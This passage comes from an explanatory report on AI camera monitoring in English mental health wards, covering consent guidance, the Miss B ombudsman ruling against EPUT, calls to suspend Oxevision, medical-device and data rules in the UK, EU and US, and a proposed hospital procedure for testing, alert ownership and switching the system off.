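The complaint about the Camden and Islington trial reached the national press in December 2021 and prompted a forum of mental health nurse directors to write guidance. The working group included six directors of nursing, a patient representative, a carer representative and Oxehealth's UK managing director. The group knew of no other supplier in the UK. Odunlade and colleagues report that the group left the company out of some sensitive discussions, but Oxehealth still helped write guidance on a product it sells.

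According to the guidance, the only purpose of camera monitoring is to support safety, and it must not replace staff's visible presence or engagement with patients. Each hospital can choose its own consent model.

The guidance advises against using cameras in only some rooms on a ward, because staff would have to follow different procedures for different patients. That is a real danger, since a nurse might expect an alert from a room where the camera is off. But the advice is hard to follow if each patient can refuse monitoring. If each of 12 patients has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only 28%. A ward that respects refusals will usually be partly monitored, so its staff need a reliable way to see which cameras are off.

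Odunlade and colleagues also argue for monitoring by comparing death rates. In 2019/20, unexpected or unintended events caused one death per 2,700 occupied bed days in mental health hospitals and one per 26,000 in general hospitals. The mental health figure represents 2,469 deaths in a year. But the guidance also reports 1,109 suicides among mental health inpatients across the UK between 2009 and 2019, or roughly 100 a year. Either most of the 2,469 deaths had other causes or the count included people who were not in hospital. In both cases, the tenfold difference is little help in estimating how many deaths a bedroom camera could prevent.

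In 2025, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published principles for all digital technology in mental health inpatient care. According to the Care Quality Commission, clinicians can use them to decide whether a technology is appropriate, effective and the least restrictive option. NHS England has since told every mental health trust to review its use of visual monitoring. Its position on consent is stricter than that of the nurse directors. It told the BBC that trusts may use such monitoring only with "patient and family consent in place" (Woodward, *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*).

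The Care Quality Commission updated its guide for inspectors in August 2025. The guide also covers newer radar systems that show staff a stick figure or a dot instead of a picture.

| | Scope | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse directors' guidance, 2022 | Camera monitoring on mental health wards | Each hospital chooses its model |
| NHS England, 2025 principles and later statement | Digital technology on mental health wards | Patient and family consent for visual monitoring |
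| Care Quality Commission guide, 2025 | Contactless monitoring on mental health wards | Consent or a best-interests decision, but for detained patients the principles of the Mental Health Act code and the patient's views |
| Hospital in Chuncheon | AI-PAM in shared rooms | Written consent |

These positions differ most for a detained patient who understands the system and refuses it. Under NHS England's statement, the camera should be off. Under the Care Quality Commission's guide, staff must consider the refusal but could arguably leave the camera on if they can justify doing so under the code.

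The guide is more specific about daily practice. Each patient should have an individual care plan or risk assessment that covers the technology, and staff need training. Signs must be clear and give contact details for the person in charge of the surveillance. The guide forbids covert use and says hospitals should not use the technology to reduce staff numbers. That last rule is in some tension with the economic studies of Oxevision, where the savings depend mainly on fewer hours of one-to-one observation.

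None of these documents is law, but the Care Quality Commission can enforce the regulations behind its guide, which cover consent, dignity, safe care and staffing.

### Miss B's complaint

A patient known as Miss B entered an EPUT ward in October 2021. Staff first observed her one-to-one and later allowed her to be alone in her room, where Oxevision monitored her. She told Woodward that staff interrupted her showers to say they were getting "loads of alerts" and ask her to hurry. They also gave her contradictory answers about whether the system was recording her and how long it kept the video. She stayed on the ward for another five to six months and said her anxiety during that time was the worst it had ever been.

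Her complaint went to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS in England. The ombudsman partly upheld it in 2026, in March according to Stop Oxevision and in April according to Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*. It found that EPUT had failed to:

- seek Miss B's consent
- give her adequate information about the system
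- turn the camera off when she asked
- keep enough records to explain how staff used the system in her care.

The ombudsman told EPUT to pay Miss B £925 and change its policies. The ombudsman's chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, said the use of such technology must follow national guidelines and that this had not happened. Much, possibly all, of Miss B's stay came before the nurse directors published their guidance in September 2022. Hospitals therefore had duties to explain monitoring and record its use even before anyone wrote guidance on cameras.

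Because records were missing, EPUT could not show that monitoring Miss B had been a clinical decision, and she could not check whether it was. In another case, Tammy Smith told Hits Radio that there was no clear record that her daughter, Sophie Alderman, had understood the camera or consented to it.

### EPUT moves to opt-in

EPUT carried out a rapid review after the ombudsman's decision. According to board minutes quoted by Stop Oxevision, the review identified two options, pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls. The trust kept the system and made it opt-in, so the camera stays off until a patient gives informed consent. It also commissioned a wider review of the technology.

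The trust already had reason to doubt its consent process. An assurance review in 2025 gave only "limited assurance" about consent for Oxevision, a rating that auditors typically use when they find significant weaknesses. The document list in the Lampard Inquiry's *Hearing Day 55 Evidence* attributes the review to the audit firm TIAA. It also includes versions 10 and 12 of EPUT's operating procedure for Oxevision. But Beverly Switzer, the healthcare assistant who used Oxevision for observations, did not recall ever receiving the procedure.

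Opt-in consent addresses the failures in Miss B's case if staff explain the system properly and accept a refusal. It does not stop staff from muting alerts or recording a camera reading as a completed check. If staff visit monitored patients less often, those patients could be worse off than patients who refuse monitoring.

Rachel Harger, a solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that consent was "not a cure-all", because patients can only meaningfully agree to something that is clinically justified and properly explained. On this view, weak evidence of benefit undermines consent. The counterargument is that patients often agree to care with uncertain benefits, provided someone tells them about the uncertainty. By that standard, a consent form for Oxevision would have to state that research has not established whether the system reduces self-harm.

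Harger also expects other trusts to face similar complaints. LIO replied that unmonitored bedrooms put patients at immediate risk, and that its system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on EPUT's wards. These figures, like the company's count of 1,774 incidents, do not measure how much harm the system prevented.

### The calls for suspension

In December 2025, lawyers for several groups asked Baroness Lampard, chair of the Lampard Inquiry, to recommend that EPUT safely suspend its use of Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. The suspension would cover wards for adults, older adults and children, and last until her final report. Law firms acting for bereaved families and the charity INQUEST supported the request, according to Stop Oxevision. The National Survivor User Network, an organisation led by people who have used mental health services, wants an immediate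 end to the use of Oxevision in every NHS setting (NSUN's *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*).

Lampard told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) on 6 July that she shared some of the concerns about technology on wards. Before the October hearings, she said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). She also said the evidence on monitoring technology could matter to mental health units across the country.

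Lampard had not made an interim recommendation on Oxevision by 21 October 2026, when campaigners repeated their request for one in Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026). By then they wanted the system removed nationally as well as in Essex. Lampard's final recommendations are not due until 2028. An interim recommendation would not legally bind a hospital, although ignoring one would be hard to defend after another death.

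Other bodies can act in the meantime, but each oversees only part of the system. The Care Quality Commission inspects the care, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office regulates the use of personal data. Stop Oxevision accuses these regulators and NHS England of passing responsibility to one another. NHS England wrote to trusts in 2023 and later referred ten of them to the Care Quality Commission, but the referrals followed a review by the campaigners. Williamson reported in June that the Information Commissioner's Office had opened an investigation into the company, but Hits Radio reported in October only that lawyers had asked for one.

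### Which functions are medical devices

One camera can have several functions, and a regulator may have assessed only some of them. Pulse measurement is the clearest example of a medical device function, because staff use the reading to judge a patient's physical condition. According to the Care Quality Commission, a sleep-monitoring function is also cleared as a medical device in the UK, and some NHS trusts are testing it on a small scale.

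It is less clear whether location and bed-exit alerts are medical devices. Under UK law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a listed medical purpose. The list includes preventing disease and monitoring or treating an injury, but not preventing an injury. A supplier that promises only to tell staff when a patient gets up may therefore fall outside the rules, but one that claims to monitor a disease is probably covered. Software that counts how often staff wash their hands has no medical purpose for the person on camera.

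In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Oxehealth's vital signs software in 2021 for occasional measurements of pulse and breathing in adults who are keeping still in single rooms. The FDA's description excludes patients who need continuous monitoring of vital signs, and the software is not meant to be the only check on someone's physical health. The authorisation does not cover alerts that a patient has spent a long time in the bathroom. Its conditions do not bind English hospitals, but they show how narrow a clearance can be.

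The FDA puts under-mattress bed-exit monitors in its lowest-risk class and does not review them before sale. A ceiling camera does not fit that description, so its regulatory status depends on what its maker claims it does.

A hospital can search the FDA's public databases and the MHRA's device register, but it should look up the exact function and software version as well as the product name. Registration with the MHRA does not mean the agency has tested or approved a device. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier to list every alert and say whether a regulator has assessed it, and on what evidence. If no regulator has assessed an alert, the hospital's own testing may be the only independent check.

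### Rules in the European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, video that reveals something about an identifiable patient's health is sensitive data. The hospital needs a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care, and must assess the risks before starting large-scale monitoring. The UK has kept very similar rules. Consent under data protection law is separate from consent to care, so a hospital may be allowed to process the video without the patient's consent but still need their consent to put a working camera over the bed.

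The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extra duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties, and the new dates affect hospital cameras differently:

- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to a list of sensitive uses that includes monitoring and evaluating workers. Software that scores individual nurses on hand washing would probably be high-risk.
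- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in regulated products. This can include medical devices that an outside body must assess, such as software that measures pulse.

Hospitals that use a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties may not apply at all to a bed-exit alert that is neither a medical device nor a way to evaluate staff, even though a missed alert can lead to a broken hip.

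Since February 2025, EU law has barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a hospital could not use its cameras to rate how cheerful its nurses look.

### Rules in the United States

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, allows hospitals to use identifiable video for treatment and hospital operations without a patient's written authorisation. A supplier that handles the video for them must sign a contract to protect it. One way to anonymise data under HIPAA is to remove a list of identifiers, including full-face images and any date more precise than a year, so blurred video with such a date attached does not meet that standard.

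State rules vary. California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone involved agrees, which is a good reason to turn off camera audio. Illinois lets nursing home residents install their own cameras but requires a roommate's consent. That law does not apply to hospitals but offers a model for their shared rooms. Illinois also restricts the collection of biometric data such as face geometry, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the restriction does not cover health workers' data collected for treatment, payment or hospital operations.

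Accreditation rules are strictest where a patient might attempt suicide. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, says video monitoring cannot replace one-to-one observation of a patient at high risk, because a remote observer cannot step in immediately. It makes an exception when being in the room would be unsafe for staff. Federal rules allow video monitoring of a patient who is both restrained and in seclusion, but trained staff must be close by and must use both video and audio.

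For staff, union agreements can fill some of the gaps. Since a 1997 decision by the National Labor Relations Board, American employers have generally had to negotiate with a union before installing hidden cameras. Nurses at 17 HCA hospitals have won contract protections that concern AI more broadly. An agreement on cameras would need to specify who may watch the recordings, for what purpose and for how long, because a manager who has to tell nurses about new software can still use it against them.

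The UK government is also considering hospital cameras that use no detection software. In September 2026, it announced work on cameras that provide video feeds from above newborn babies' cots (Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026)).

### A procedure for hospitals

The English guidance covers consent, training and the purpose of monitoring in some detail. The technical steps below are mostly based on failures on wards and in tests.

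| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Record each patient's decision and care plan | Care Quality Commission guide |
| Test on the ward before alerts go live | Gap between published scores and results in new settings |
| Name an owner for each alert | Muted and ignored alerts |
| Log missed events | Company counts that include only successes |
| Limit disciplinary use | Partly the Care Quality Commission guide, partly nurses' fears about recordings |
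| Retest after software updates | Lower sensitivity in newer versions of one model |
| Set criteria for switching off | EPUT's case and evidence of staff skipping checks |

#### Recording decisions

Staff should record who made the decision, what they told the patient and when they will ask again. They should also record every request to switch a camera off and the reason for any refusal, because staff refused such a request from Miss B. Someone should walk round the ward every week and compare each camera's status with the record.

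#### Testing before alerts go live

The hospital can run the software for a few weeks without sending alerts, as Ocuvera did in the first stage of its studies. Ordinary precautions have to continue because nobody will be responding to the system. Reviewers then watch video from randomly chosen hours and note every bed exit. If they watched only the hours when the software would have sent an alert, they would never find the exits it missed.

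This takes a lot of time. On the hypothetical ward with two risky exits per bed per day, capturing 50 exits would require 600 hours of single-bed video, which would take 30 hours to review at 20 times normal speed. If the software detected 47 of the 50, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. Reviewing enough video to capture 200 exits would take 120 hours, and 190 detections would narrow the range to 91–97%.

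A single ward has too few falls to test fall detection in this way. Staff could instead stage falls in the ward's rooms, including behind the bed, beside a drawn curtain and slowly off a chair. The software will probably do better on staged falls than on patients' falls, so a poor result is a strong warning, but a good one is only mildly reassuring.

The hospital should set the minimum acceptable test result before it sees any data. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the cameras may be tempted to accept any result.

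#### A named owner for each alert

An inquest also heard that someone had muted the alert for Elise Sebastian's bedroom, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. She was 16 and was supposed to receive one-to-one care. The coroner heard that EPUT had since changed the alert system.

At any moment, one person on the ward should be responsible for each type of alert, with a named deputy to cover breaks. Silencing the sound should leave the alert open until someone records having seen the patient. If nobody does so within a set time, which has to be shorter than the lead time for that kind of event, the system should call the deputy. Each hospital has to set its own minimum response until the national standards that Jill Archibald recommended exist.

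#### A log of missed events

After every fall, injury or act of self-harm, staff should record whether the camera was on, whether it covered the place, whether it sent an alert and when someone arrived. Hospitals can use these records to distinguish software failures from late responses and gaps in coverage, which need different remedies. Staff should also log events outside the camera's view, and the hospital should include data from the log in the balancing measures it already tracks.

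Someone has to save any video needed for an investigation before the system deletes it, which AI-PAM does within a day. The night manager or another person on duty at weekends needs the authority to save a clip, and the hospital needs a rule for deleting it after the investigation.

#### Limits on disciplinary use

The Care Quality Commission describes contactless monitoring as a therapeutic tool that hospitals should not use as general security cameras. It allows exceptions such as corroborating an allegation that staff abused a patient. A hospital can also ban routine searches of video for staff mistakes and require written approval for each exception from someone outside the ward's management. It should tell staff about the exceptions before turning the cameras on.

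Limits on using video in staff discipline should depend on how serious the allegation is. Hospitals would be justified in searching the recordings over deliberate violence, for example, but not over a late break. A complete ban would go too far, because patients also need protection from staff.

#### Retesting after updates

A hospital can retest the software on 50 staged falls filmed in its own rooms. A loss of sensitivity like the one Junca and Junca found across three Gemini versions would cut detections from 43 to about 35. Filming staff instead of patients would avoid storing patients' video for years.

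The supplier's contract should require notice before every update and let the hospital return to the earlier version. The hospital should test each update on video clips of both falls and ordinary activity, because an update could detect more falls but also send far more false alerts. The hospital should repeat the test after changes to cameras, beds, lighting or uniforms, which can also affect detection.

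#### When to switch it off

EPUT's board had to choose between a pause and new controls after the ombudsman had already ruled against the trust. A hospital can make that decision easier by writing the criteria before installation. The figures here are examples:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A camera is on although the patient has refused | Switch it off at once and check every other room |
| Staff mute an alert and nobody visits the patient | Stop relying on alerts until managers know why |
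| Staff miss or delay more than 5% of in-person checks in a week | Stop using camera readings on that ward until checks recover |
| The typical response to bed-exit alerts takes longer than the measured lead time | Add staff, reduce the number of alerts or stop them |
| The supplier updates the software without notice | Treat the alerts as untested until the ward has repeated its tests |

The person who applies the criteria for stopping the system should not depend on the project's success. A manager who promised savings from the system, for example, has a reason to delay stopping it and wait for more data.

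Switching cameras off can be dangerous if staff have come to depend on the alerts. The hospital should first restore any in-person checks and bedside sitters it has cut, and tell every shift which rooms will no longer have alerts. If it cannot find enough people to do this, it has been relying on the cameras to replace staff.
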